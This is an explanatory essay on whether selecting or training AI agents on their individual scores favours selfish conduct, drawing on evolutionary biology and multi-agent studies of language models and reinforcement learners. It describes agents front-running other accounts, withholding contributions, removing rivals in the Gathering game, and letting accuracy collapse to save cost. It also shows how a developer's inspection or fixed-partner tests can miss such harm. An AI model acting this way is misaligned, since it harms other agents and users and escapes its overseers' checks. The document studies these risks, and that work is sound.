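# Does selecting agents on individual performance favour selfish ones?

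## What is selected, and what "selfish" means

Developers of learning systems usually build many versions, measure how each performs, keep or copy the ones that score best and discard the rest. If each system's score counts only its own results, and the systems affect one another, this practice may favour systems that gain at the others' expense. Whether it does depends on what the score measures, which systems interact, and whether the process copies behaviour or ways of learning. Biologists have studied the same problem in animals since Darwin, and much of the vocabulary comes from them, including the awkward word "selfish".

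Suppose a firm runs a thousand copies of a trading program, each with its own account and small random differences in its settings. Each month the firm closes the accounts with the lowest profit and reopens them with copies of the most profitable programs. Some programs happen to buy just ahead of large orders from the firm's other accounts and then sell to those accounts at a higher price. The firm as a whole earns nothing from these trades, but they raise the programs' own profits at the other accounts' expense. The firm ranks programs by their own profit, so it copies these ones and the behaviour becomes more common. Nobody intended this behaviour, and the program doesn't need to represent the accounts it trades against.

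### Agents, rewards and scores

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and acts on it. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. In an agent built on a neural network, the policy is encoded in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In an agent built on a large language model, a network that produces text, the policy also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every task, so two agents with the same weights can behave differently if their system prompts differ.

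Reward is a number that the designer's code returns after an action or at the end of an episode. Training by reward changes the agent's weights so that actions that tended to precede high reward become more likely. The trained agent need not have reward, or anything else, as a goal.

Here, selection means any process that uses a score to keep, copy or amplify some agents, policies or prompts over others. An individual score counts only the outcome of the agent being judged, such as the profit of a single trading account. Crediting every account with the profit of the whole trading desk would be using a group score.

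*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights, as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. It compares gradient descent to the development of a single organism. It treats developers', consumers' and regulators' choices about which models to use, ban or copy as closer to the forces that decide whether an organism survives and reproduces.

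Selection of that second sort can work without training. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty agents on the same language model with fixed weights. The agents differed only in their system prompts, and earned or lost currency by answering arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one drawn from the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned how the market paid, but the populations still changed their behaviour within 25 rounds.

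### Where selection on an individual score occurs

The most literal case of selection in machine learning is population-based training, which alternates ordinary training with copying. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind developed it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). One version they used for game-playing agents works as follows.

1. Start a population of between 10 and 80 networks, each with its own weights and its own hyperparameters, the settings (such as the size of each adjustment) that govern how training changes the weights.
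2. Train each network separately for one to ten million steps, and score it by the reward it collected in its last ten episodes.
3. Rank the population. A network in the bottom 20% gives up its weights and settings and takes those of a network drawn at random from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and resume training.
5. After many such rounds, keep the network with the highest score.

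On fifteen levels of DeepMind Lab, a suite of three-dimensional game environments, a population of 40 networks averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for 40 networks trained without copying. The members of these populations never played one another, so one member's score affected the others only through the ranking. The experiments therefore show how effective copying by individual score can be, but not what it does to agents who can help or hurt each other.

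In this method, the score that decides which networks get copied need not be the quantity that training improves, so a designer can train for one thing and select for another. Each copy keeps the settings of the learning process as well as the behaviour learned so far. The method is also greedy, in that it copies whatever scores best at the moment. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that this can lower performance later in training, for instance by favouring networks that cut the size of their adjustments too early. The score leaves out a network's own future performance, just as the score in the trading firm leaves out other agents' losses.

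In a league, agents train by playing one another in games designed so that one side's win is the other's loss. Which versions stay on as opponents or as parents of new versions depends partly on their win records.

A milder form of selection happens in almost every training project. Developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at intervals and release the one that does best on some test. Automatic prompt optimisation does the same with text. Tools such as PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt, which Pilgrim and colleagues cite as forerunners of their own set-up, generate variants of a prompt, try them on a task and produce new variants from the ones that score well. The Darwin Gödel Machine extends this to an agent's program code. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, it picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests that version on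 benchmarks.

Outside the laboratory, the copying is looser. Public leaderboards rank models by test results or users' votes, and a high place attracts customers and imitators. Customers also select when they drop one agent for another. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich describe consumer preferences as the main selective pressure in a market, where some product lines die out and others lead to further versions. They doubt that this resembles blind natural selection among AI systems closely enough to produce selfish ones, and point out that buyers can choose for docility as easily as dog breeders do. However, buyers mostly judge an agent by what it did for them, so harm to third parties affects the score only if somebody includes it.

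### Four senses of "selfish"

Much of the disagreement about whether such processes produce selfish agents arises because writers use "selfish" to mean at least four different things.

Selfish conduct is behaviour that improves the agent's own outcome and worsens that of others, whatever the agent aims at. This is the standard usage in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys, some of which call out when a predator approaches. A monkey that keeps silent draws less attention to itself and still benefits when others call. Its silence is selfish because of the effects on survival and reproduction, regardless of any intentions it may have. Dawkins (1981), defending his use of "selfish" against the philosopher Mary Midgley in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, says he would describe even an oak tree as altruistic if it grew fewer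 leaves than would suit it best and so spared the saplings around it from shade.

Language models can show selfish conduct in this sense too. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines a game in which players at a table contribute to a common pot that must reach a target. One model, Qwen3-235B, contributed less than its tablemates and so earned a higher payoff. When the population was a single table and payoff decided which models spread, selection favoured this model most, and tables then reached the target less often than when the experimenters drew models at random. The result depends on the population being very small. From seven or eight agents upward, selection favoured a different model at moderate and high risk.

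A selfish objective is a goal, inside the agent, that gives weight only to the agent's own outcome. According to Boudry and Friederich, a clear case would be a system that understands what it is and how people trained it, and whose unconditional goals include its own continued existence, whatever its designers want. A chess program does not meet this description. One can say that it "wants" to win, but that goal ends with the game, and the program has no conception of itself that could extend the goal further.

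A replicator is whatever gets copied, and calling it "selfish" is a figure of speech. In evolutionary biology the replicator is usually the gene, and a gene can be selfish while its bearer is altruistic. Dawkins explains maternal care this way. Genes that make a mother look after her young tend to survive because her young carry copies of them, and neglected young are more likely to die. Sterile worker ants are the extreme case, since they leave no offspring and spend their lives raising the queen's, yet the genes behind their labour spread through the relatives they help.

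In a population of AI agents, the counterpart of a gene is a set of weights or a prompt. In eight of the ten runs of one market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, every prompt in the final population descended from a single founder. That lineage can be called a successful replicator, but we can't infer from its success alone how the agents carrying it treated others. Boudry and Friederich think this kind of description adds little when a person does the choosing. For example, breeders' taste already explains cocker spaniels' floppy ears, so we don't need to say that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing irresistible puppies.

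The remaining sense of "selfish" is indifference that happens to harm others, and the same market provides an example. Every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and each token of output (a word or part of one) cost the agent 1 unit. Over the 25 rounds, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and the share of correct answers fell from 37% to 10%, because the model calculates badly when it does not write out its working. Some of the surviving prompts began with phrases like "You are a silent calculator". Where the experimenters replaced agents at random, accuracy ended at 67%, so rewording the prompts does not by itself explain the drop.

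Such a market would serve customers badly. But the errors earned the agents nothing, since an equally brief agent with correct answers would have made the same money. Pilgrim and colleagues say that the outcome resembles selfish behaviour although no agent pursued its own interest. It is hard to distinguish from selfish conduct because the same habit produced both the saving and the harm. The outcome also differs from specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a stated measure without achieving what the measure was meant to capture, because nobody had given these agents a measure to exploit.

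The argument that individual selection favours selfish agents applies to selfish conduct. It does not by itself show that selection favours selfish objectives, because a score depends on what an agent does. Two agents that act alike in every scored situation receive the same score, whatever their goals, so selection cannot favour one over the other. A selfish objective might still spread if it helped an agent find gains in situations its predecessors never met, but this would need evidence. One way to tell a selfish objective from a habit of taking would be to change the payoffs so that helping others benefits the agent more than taking does. An agent with only the habit would keep taking, whereas one that pursued its own outcome and understood the change would start to help.

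Evidence that selfish agents spread under selection can be weak evidence that selection creates selfish goals. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), models and prompts spread according to payoff. In groups of 64, prompts with a "Selfish" attitude came to dominate in every game, with poor results for the group. In groups of four, "Collective" prompts stayed common in two of the games. The experimenters had supplied both attitudes at the start, so selection only changed how many agents carried each one.

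### The donation game

A small game makes selfish conduct precise. In the donation game two agents each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. To cooperate is to pay a cost c so that the other receives a benefit b, where b is greater than c. To defect is to pay nothing and give nothing. For two trading accounts, cooperating might mean passing on a price signal that is worth 2 to the other account, at a cost of 1 in forgone profit. With b = 2 and c = 1 the payoffs are these, the first agent's before the second's:

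| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| First agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever the other agent does, because cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1. But if both defect, each gets 0, which is less than the 1 each would get if both cooperated. A social dilemma is a situation like this, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

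The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the evolution of altruism with a prisoner's dilemma closely related to the donation game. Two altruists get 11 each, two selfish organisms get 5 each, and a selfish organism paired with an altruist gets 20 while the altruist gets 0. Being selfish therefore gains an organism 9 against an altruist and 5 against another selfish organism. In the donation game this advantage is the same against either partner, which makes the arithmetic of selection easier to follow. Individual scoring ranks the defector in a mixed pair above the cooperator, at 2 against −1. Scoring pairs by their combined payoff favours cooperation instead, since two cooperators total 2, a mixed pair 1 and two defectors 0.

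## The argument, premise by premise

In the donation game, a defector scores more than the cooperator it meets. It takes five premises to get from this to the claim that selection spreads selfish behaviour through a population of learning agents.

1. Agents differ in how they treat others.
2. The difference carries over to whatever the process copies, so a copy treats others much as the original did.
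3. The score counts only the agent's own outcome.
4. Conduct that costs others raises an agent's score relative to its rivals' scores.
5. Nothing else removes such conduct as fast as copying spreads it.

If all five premises are true, agents that gain at others' expense leave more copies than other agents, and their share of the population grows each round. The premises don't include the intentions of designers or agents, so those intentions can change this outcome only by making a premise false. For example, a designer who notices the problem and retrains the offending agents may make premise 5 false.

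### Selection pressure and competitive pressure

Hammond and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI systems in cautious terms. They consider it plausible that evolution gave humans dispositions such as aggression, selfishness and dishonesty, and think that training in competitive settings could do the same to AI systems. This might happen when developers select systems on their performance relative to other agents, since one agent's loss is then another's gain. It might also happen when the agents' objectives conflict directly, as when several agents each have the task of controlling the same limited resource. (Dan Hendrycks made a broader case about competition among AI systems in 2023, which a later section takes up.)

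In this argument, a disposition is largely independent of the goal someone assigns to an agent, but it affects how the agent pursues that goal. Two purchasing agents could both be told to buy cheaply, and selection could still favour the one that deceives suppliers.

They also distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist even when adaptation is impossible. Two trading programs that bid for the same shares are competing, but if the firm never alters or replaces either, no behaviour spreads. Conversely, a developer who keeps every network that passes a fixed test is selecting among networks that need not compete. The five premises are about selection, and competition is relevant because it is one reason harming others might raise an agent's relative score.

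Hammond and colleagues expect AI systems to change faster under selection than organisms do, because developers can rewrite and recombine software almost freely. They are less definite about the direction of that change. They describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which language-model agents played a repeated social dilemma and later generations could inherit the strategies of successful agents. Cooperation stayed at around 80–90% in populations of Claude. In populations of GPT-4 it began at around 70% and declined, and in populations of Gemini it was often below 60%. All the populations faced the same kind of selection, so selecting for individual success did not by itself determine what happened to cooperation.

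### The Price equation

George Price found a general equation for how much the average value of a trait changes in one round of copying. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it in steps like these.

1. Give each agent i a number zᵢ for the trait. Here z is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, so the average of z is the share of cooperators.
2. Let qᵢ be the agent's share of the population before copying and qᵢ′ the share that its copies make up afterwards. Its relative fitness is wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ. An agent with w = 2 doubles its share. Because both sets of shares add up to 1, the population average of w is 1.
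3. Copies may differ from the original, so write their trait as zᵢ + Δzᵢ.
4. The new average of the trait is the sum of qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) over all agents, and the old average is the sum of qᵢzᵢ. Writing E for a population average, the difference between them is E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz).
5. Since E(w) = 1, the term E(z) equals E(w)E(z). The first two terms are then E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the definition of the covariance of w and z.

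The result is the Price equation:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is the selection part of the change. It is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The other part, transmission, is the average difference between originals and their copies, weighted by how many copies each original leaves.

Price also showed that the covariance equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line of w against z, multiplied by the variance of z. The variance measures how much agents differ in z. If it is zero, there is nothing to select, so the argument needs premise 1. Premise 2 keeps the transmission part close to zero. Premises 3 and 4 make the slope negative for cooperation if a higher score brings more copies. By premise 5, neither deletion nor retraining offsets the result.

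The transmission part can be large when AI systems design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a process in which humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, but the program determines what those descendants are like. If each program designs a worse successor, fitness can fall towards zero. In such a lineage, how a program treats others may be a poor guide to what its descendants will do. Copying a network's weights exactly avoids this problem, at least until further training changes them.

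The Price equation is an identity, true of any change in any population, and it can't be used to predict anything until somebody supplies the fitnesses. Gardner reports that some critics compare it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that somebody new to football needs to know this, and that the equation likewise defines selection. The equation shows that selection reduces cooperation whenever cooperation covaries negatively with relative fitness, but somebody still has to find out whether it does in a given population.

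### Starting from 90% cooperators

In one example, a large population plays the donation game in new random pairs each round, with b = 2 and c = 1. Every agent also receives a base score of 2, which keeps all scores positive. The process copies agents in proportion to their scores, and copies behave exactly like their originals. At the start, 90% of the agents cooperate.

Agents of both types meet a cooperator nine times out of ten, so they receive 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average. A cooperator scores 2 + 1.8 − 1 = 2.8 and a defector scores 2 + 1.8 = 3.8. The mean score is 0.9 × 2.8 + 0.1 × 3.8 = 2.90. After copying, cooperators make up 0.9 × 2.8 / 2.90 = 86.9% of the population.

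The Price equation gives the same answer. A cooperator's relative fitness is 2.8/2.9 and a defector's is 3.8/2.9, so the slope is −1/2.9, or −0.345. The variance of the trait is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The transmission part is zero, so the total change is the slope times the variance, which is −0.031, a fall of 3.1 percentage points.

| Rounds of copying | Cooperators | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Mean score |
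|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 2.80 | 3.80 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 86.9% | 2.74 | 3.74 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 64.3% | 2.29 | 3.29 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 17.5% | 1.35 | 2.35 | 2.18 |
| 15 | 0.9% | 1.02 | 2.02 | 2.01 |

The mean is heading for 2.0, the base score, because in a population of defectors nobody gives anybody anything.

How fast this happens depends on the copying rule. With a base score of 20 instead of 2, the advantage of 1 matters much less, and the first round lowers the cooperators' share only to 89.6%. Ranking speeds up the decline because it ignores the size of the gap. Under the rule from population-based training, copies of agents from the top fifth of the population replace the bottom fifth. If each agent plays often enough for its score to match its expected score, the cooperators' share falls from 90% to 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% in five rounds. Hammond and colleagues call this factor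 the intensity of selection and regard it as crucial for predicting outcomes.

Premise 5 matters here too. Suppose a developer inspects the agents before each round of copying and deletes 30% of the defectors but no cooperators. At the start, cooperation spreads, because a defector's average contribution to the next round is 0.7 × 3.8 = 2.66, less than a cooperator's 2.8. But the inspection fails if cooperators make up less than two-thirds of the population. When they make up half, a cooperator scores 2 and a defector 3, so a defector's average contribution is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and defectors increase. A safeguard that works while selfish conduct is rare may therefore stop working once such conduct is common.

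### Why the average score falls

In this example the process favours the better scorers every round, yet everyone's score falls. The final defectors score 2.0, less than the 2.8 that cooperators scored when they lost the first comparison. This seems to contradict the best-known theorem about natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the version that Harris proves, each type has a fixed fitness and there is no mutation. Mean fitness then rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, so it cannot fall, because a variance is never negative.

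In the first round of the example, the variance in scores is 0.09 and the mean is 2.90, so by this theorem the mean should rise by 0.031. That would happen if cooperators still scored 2.8 and defectors 3.8. But those scores came from a population in which 90% cooperated. After copying, only 86.9% cooperate, so every agent receives 0.062 less from its partners. The mean therefore changes by 0.031 − 0.062 = −0.031. The theorem in this form does not apply, because scores depend on who else is present.

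Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, describes this pattern for a population whose members vary in selfishness. Selection favours the more selfish ones, which by itself raises average fitness, but everyone then has more selfish partners and does worse. Fisher restricted his theorem to the first of these changes and attributed the rest to what he called deterioration of the environment. *Host–parasite coevolution* reproduces a passage in which he says that evolutionary changes in other organisms probably contribute more to this deterioration than changes in climate.

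For decades many biologists took Fisher's theorem to cover the whole change in mean fitness, and rejected it when models showed that mean fitness could fall. Price's reconstruction of Fisher's proof resolved the contradiction by showing that the theorem covers only part of the change. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* reports that mathematical population geneticists now agree that the theorem is true, but that many doubt its biological significance because it is only partial. Gardner thinks the partial result is significant because it identifies which individuals selection favours. In the donation game it correctly identifies the defectors, but we can't infer from it that the population will do better.

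The geneticist Sewall Wright had also recognised that selection can lower mean fitness when each type's fitness depends on how common it is. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* splits the effect of a type's share on mean fitness into two parts, the difference in fitness between the types and the average change in everyone's fitness as the share changes. For cooperators in the donation game, these are −1 and +2, so mean fitness would rise by 1 for each unit increase in their share. But the direction of selection depends only on the difference between the types, which is −1, so the cooperators' share falls and mean fitness falls with it.

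A developer could easily miss this loss. Suppose the developer keeps a copy of the original population, 90% of them cooperators, and tests each new generation against it. As defectors take over, the average test score rises from 2.90 towards 3.80 because the test partners never change. But the average score the agents get with one another falls from 2.90 to 2.0. To detect the loss, the developer has to test the new agents against one another.

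### Scoring against rivals

Defecting in the donation game leaves an agent 1 point better off than cooperating, so it is the better choice by any standard that counts only the agent's own outcome. Premise 4 is broader because it concerns the agent's score relative to its rivals. An agent can improve its relative score by making others do worse, even if its own score also falls somewhat.

Whether this matters depends on the rule for keeping and copying agents. Under an absolute rule, whether an agent is kept or copied depends only on its own score. For example, a firm might keep every trading program that earns more than a fixed sum. A relative rule compares agents' scores, as when the firm drops the lowest-earning fifth of its programs.

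Suppose that N agents would all have scored the same, and one of them does something that costs it s and does total harm h, spread evenly over its N − 1 rivals. Under an absolute rule this never pays, because the agent's own score falls by s. Under ranking, it pays if each rival loses more than the agent does:

h/(N − 1) > s

If s = 1 and h = 3, the agent loses 1 and its rivals lose 3 in total, split equally among them. When N = 2, the only rival loses 3 and the agent comes out 2 ahead. When N = 20, each of the 19 rivals loses about 0.16 and the agent ends up about 0.84 behind them. At N = 4, the agent and each rival lose the same amount, so the agent gains no advantage.

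Copying agents in proportion to their scores leads to the same condition, because an agent's share of the copies depends on the total score. If everyone would have scored 5, but with N = 2 the agent scores 4 and its rival 2, the agent supplies two-thirds of the next population instead of half. With N = 20, the same losses reduce its share from 5% to 4.2%.

Biologists call it spite when an individual harms itself to harm another more. W. D. Hamilton, who worked out how natural selection can favour helping relatives, addressed spite in a 1970 paper. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) explain in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* that Hamilton measured the genetic similarity between two individuals relative to the average of the whole population. That average includes each individual's perfect similarity to itself, so everybody else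 falls below it. In a population of N, an individual's relatedness to others is −1/(N − 1), which is −1 for two individuals and about −0.05 for twenty. Harming a negatively related rival therefore counts in an individual's favour, which gives the inequality above as the condition for harm to spread.

Patel and colleagues accept the condition but classify the behaviour as selfish, because harming rivals at random benefits the individual that does it by reducing the competition its offspring face. They apply this to an older model in which animals keep others out by holding larger territories than they need. In their re-analysis, the territory size at which selection stops is inversely proportional to the number of animals. The predictions match those of the older model, but the large territories turn out to benefit their holders by reducing competition.

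The same question of naming arises for AI agents. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point to lower its only rival's score by 3. This behaviour spreads whether we call it harmful to the agent, because its score falls, or beneficial, because it gains copies.

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, built population size into the general theory of evolutionarily stable strategies, which are strategies that resist invasion by a rare alternative when nearly everybody uses them. Earlier theory had assumed an infinite population, in which one individual has no noticeable effect on the average. Schaffer found that in a finite population, the stable strategy involves lowering competitors' payoffs as well as raising one's own. This effect is stronger in smaller populations. Schaffer then applied the idea to firms in *Are profit-maximisers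 the best survivors?*. The economist Milton Friedman had suggested that the firms that survive behave as if they maximised profit. But a firm with market power can give up some profit in a way that costs its profit-maximising rivals even more, so profit-maximisers are not necessarily the best survivors.

A player can also do this kind of harm by not helping. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, discuss a game in which each of N players may put one unit into a pot, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among all players. If r is greater than N, each unit contributed returns more than one unit to its contributor, so contributing raises a player's payoff whatever the others do. With N = 4 and r = 6, each player gains 5 if all four contribute. If one holds back, that player gains 4.5 and the other three gain 3.5 each. The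 player who held back is 0.5 worse off than if it had contributed, but has the highest score of the four. Selection that ranks these players and copies the winner therefore eliminates contributing, even though contributing was in every player's own interest.

They also simulate a contest over a prize worth 3, in which a fight carries a penalty of 10. A "hawk" always fights for the prize and a "dove" never does. A single hawk among doves is more likely to take over than an agent with no advantage would be in populations of up to about 13, and less likely in larger ones. The hawk beats the dove it meets at every population size, but in a larger population its success depends more on how its score compares with those of doves that share prizes with each other.

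For machine learning, N is the number of agents the process compares with each other, which may be much smaller than the number it runs. Population-based training with 80 interacting networks would favour an act that harms others at a loss to the agent itself only if the total harm were more than 79 times that loss. With 10 networks, the harm would have to be more than 9 times the loss. But if a developer runs thousands of agents in pairs and keeps the better scorer from each pair, N is 2. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, show that this difference matters in theory. The standard equation compares each strategy with the average of the whole population and rules out spite. Their modified version bases selection on local outcomes between pairs, which allows spite to evolve.

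In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, selection favoured the low contributor at a single small table, which fits this pattern. However, Hammond and colleagues list whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance as a largely unanswered question. The theory predicts that they can be, but not how often real tasks let agents harm rivals with little loss to themselves.

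### Whether harming others pays

The argument is valid because if copies behave like their originals, and agents that gain at others' expense leave more copies, those agents' share must grow. Premises 1 and 2 are easy to satisfy, since training produces varied agents and computers copy them exactly. Premises 3 and 5 depend largely on the developer, who can score agents on something else, such as the group's performance, or look for harmful conduct and remove it.

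Premise 4 is different because it is an empirical claim about the sign of a covariance. In the donation game with random meetings, the covariance between cooperating and relative fitness is −c × p(1 − p) divided by the mean score, where p is the share of cooperators and c is what a cooperator gives up to help. It is negative for every mix of the two types because both receive the same help on average, but only cooperators give up c. The covariance may be positive if cooperators mostly meet each other, or if partners meet repeatedly and can respond to earlier moves.

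For example, the trading firm's programs that buy ahead of other accounts' orders earn more than their rivals as long as those accounts keep placing large, visible orders. If the accounts learn to split their orders, buying early brings in little and still incurs fees, so the firm's ranking starts to remove the behaviour it used to spread. This happens even though the firm's score and the programs' intentions, if they have any, have not changed.

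The sign of the covariance in a real population therefore has to be measured, and a single round of copying is weak evidence. In a small population, a few lucky agents can produce a covariance, which is why Gardner recommends defining fitness as an expected value when chance effects are not of interest. Repeated runs help, as does a comparison with random copying. The covariance may also reflect something other than the conduct in question. If more capable agents both take more from others and make fewer errors, their high scores might come from their accuracy. A developer could test this by changing only how an agent treats others and seeing whether its score relative to its rivals rises or falls.

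Individual selection "systematically" favours selfish conduct only if it does so across many tasks, population sizes and mixes of agents. In the donation game with random meetings, it favours defectors whatever the mix of cooperators and defectors, but other settings need separate arguments.

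## Agents trained on their own reward

A single agent that learns by trial and error can become selfish without any copying, because training makes some of its actions more common and others rarer. If its reward counts only its own outcome, training tends to remove actions that help others but make that outcome worse, just as copying removed cooperators from the populations described earlier.

### The gradient in the donation game

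Suppose the first agent in a donation game cooperates with probability x and the second with probability y. The first agent pays c when it cooperates and receives b when the other does, so its average payoff is

V₁ = by − cx

Gradient training changes x in the direction that raises V₁, by an amount proportional to the slope of V₁ with respect to x. That slope is −c, which depends on neither y nor b. Training therefore lowers x by the same amount whether the partner always cooperates or never does, and however large the benefit to the partner.

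If the reward were the joint payoff of both agents, training would instead raise V₁ + V₂ = (b − c)(x + y). The slope with respect to x would then be b − c, which is positive in every donation game, so the same procedure would lead to full cooperation. This slope is larger than the one under individual reward by b, the effect of the first agent's cooperation on the second, which individual reward leaves out.

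Under ranking, an agent could gain copies by giving up 1 point to make its only rival lose 3. When an agent is trained on its own reward, the same action lowers that reward, so training makes the action rarer. The action would spread only if the designer defined the reward relative to the other player's outcome.

### Learning as selection among actions

The resemblance between learning and selection has a formal basis. In the 1950s Bush and Mosteller proposed a model of learning in which a rewarded action becomes more likely.

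1. The agent cooperates with probability x and otherwise defects.
2. It receives a payoff u, on a scale that keeps all payoffs positive.
3. It moves the probability of the action it took towards 1, by a small fraction αu of the remaining distance. The other action becomes less probable by the same amount.

When the agent cooperates, x rises by αu_C(1 − x), where u_C is the average payoff from cooperating. When it defects, x falls by αu_Dx. Weighting each change by how often it happens gives the average change in x:

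x · αu_C(1 − x) − (1 − x) · αu_Dx = αx(1 − x)(u_C − u_D)

In the donation game, u_C − u_D is −c, so the average change is −αc · x(1 − x), where x is the agent's probability of cooperating. This has the same form as the covariance between cooperating and relative fitness in a population, which was −c · p(1 − p) divided by the mean score, where p is the share of cooperators.

Evolutionary game theory describes selection with the replicator dynamics, equations in which a type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that a learning model of the Bush–Mosteller kind converges to these equations in a continuous-time limit, roughly when the learning steps are small and frequent. The convergence does not always hold, and their working paper sets out conditions under which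 it does.

The result describes average change. An agent that cooperates in a given round becomes more likely to cooperate again, because every payoff is positive. Cooperation still declines because defecting brings a larger payoff and so a larger adjustment. The variation that premise 1 requires comes from exploration, since an agent that never tries defecting cannot learn by trial and error that defecting earns more. Gradient methods and the replicator dynamics both lower x in the donation game, but at different speeds. The replicator dynamics slow down when one action becomes rare, whereas the plain gradient on x stays at −c.

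### Training against copies

Developers often train an agent by self-play, against copies of itself. This might seem to remove the problem, since an agent that exploits its copy loses as much as it gains. If both players cooperate with the same probability x, each receives (b − c)x, which rises with x.

Standard training treats the partner as fixed during each update, so it does not follow that slope. With b = 2 and c = 1, suppose both copies cooperate 90% of the time, so each receives 0.9 on average. If one copy lowered its rate to 80% while the other stayed at 90%, it would receive 2 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.0, so the update lowers the rate. But both copies run the same weights, so both now cooperate 80% of the time and each receives 0.8. Each update of this size reduces the reward by 0.1 instead of raising it by the expected 0.1, and this continues until neither copy cooperates.

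The slope is missing the effect of the partner's change on the agent's own payoff. Because the players are copies, this effect equals b, the effect of the agent's cooperation on its partner. Self-play alone does not restore it. A developer can do so by crediting each action with both players' rewards, but this amounts to using a group score.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In the donation game, an agent cooperates or defects in a single move. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies games in which agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect. In these games, called sequential social dilemmas, cooperation and defection are properties of a whole policy, and the long-run payoffs of cooperative and defecting policies form a social dilemma.

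In the Gathering game, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth 1. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition. Each agent was a small neural network that estimated the future reward from each of eight actions. It learned from the reward for its own apples over 40 million steps and treated the other agent as part of the environment.

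The experimenters varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed rival stayed out of the game. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or removal lasted longer. When learning changed the rate of firing, it almost always raised it. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, removing the other brought no benefit, and the agents did not learn to do it.

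Leibo and colleagues checked whether the game was a social dilemma by matching peaceful policies from rich environments against aggressive policies from poor ones. In most of the settings that qualified, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, in which the aggressive policy earned more against either kind of opponent, but two aggressive agents earned less than two peaceful ones.

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when this bonus or the distance was larger.

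Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute both effects to the difficulty of learning each behaviour. Aiming at a rival takes more skill than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt takes more skill than hunting alone. Greater capability can therefore make agents more or less selfish depending on the game, even when each learns only from its own reward.

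In these experiments, agents with the same kind of reward behaved differently when scarcity changed what they could gain by harming another agent. The results do not show how much aggression an individual reward adds, because none of the agents received a group reward. Researchers still use Gathering, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses it to test policies that language models write as code.

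### Learning with the partner's learning in view

An agent can't change its partner's choice in a one-shot game, but in a repeated game the partner may react, which changes the gradient. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) derives the gradient for partners who respond to the previous move. Let r be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Each extra act of cooperation then lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises it by br on average, so the gradient has the same sign as br − c.

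A partner who ignores the agent's moves has r = 0, which gives −c again. For tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, r is 1 and the expression becomes b − c. With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperating pays if r is above one half. An update that treats the partner as fixed can therefore favour cooperation if the partner already reciprocates enough. But a partner with random initial settings is as likely to respond in the wrong direction as in the right one. (Large or mixed populations of learners can behave differently, as the next section explains.)

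*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared naive learners, which treat the partner as fixed, with learners that account for how the partner will learn. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent received −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. A lone defector received 0 and its partner −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, close to the −2 they would get from constant mutual defection.

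The other method, known as LOLA, evaluates the agent's policy after the partner's next learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' settings and Δθ₂ is the partner's expected step, the first agent improves

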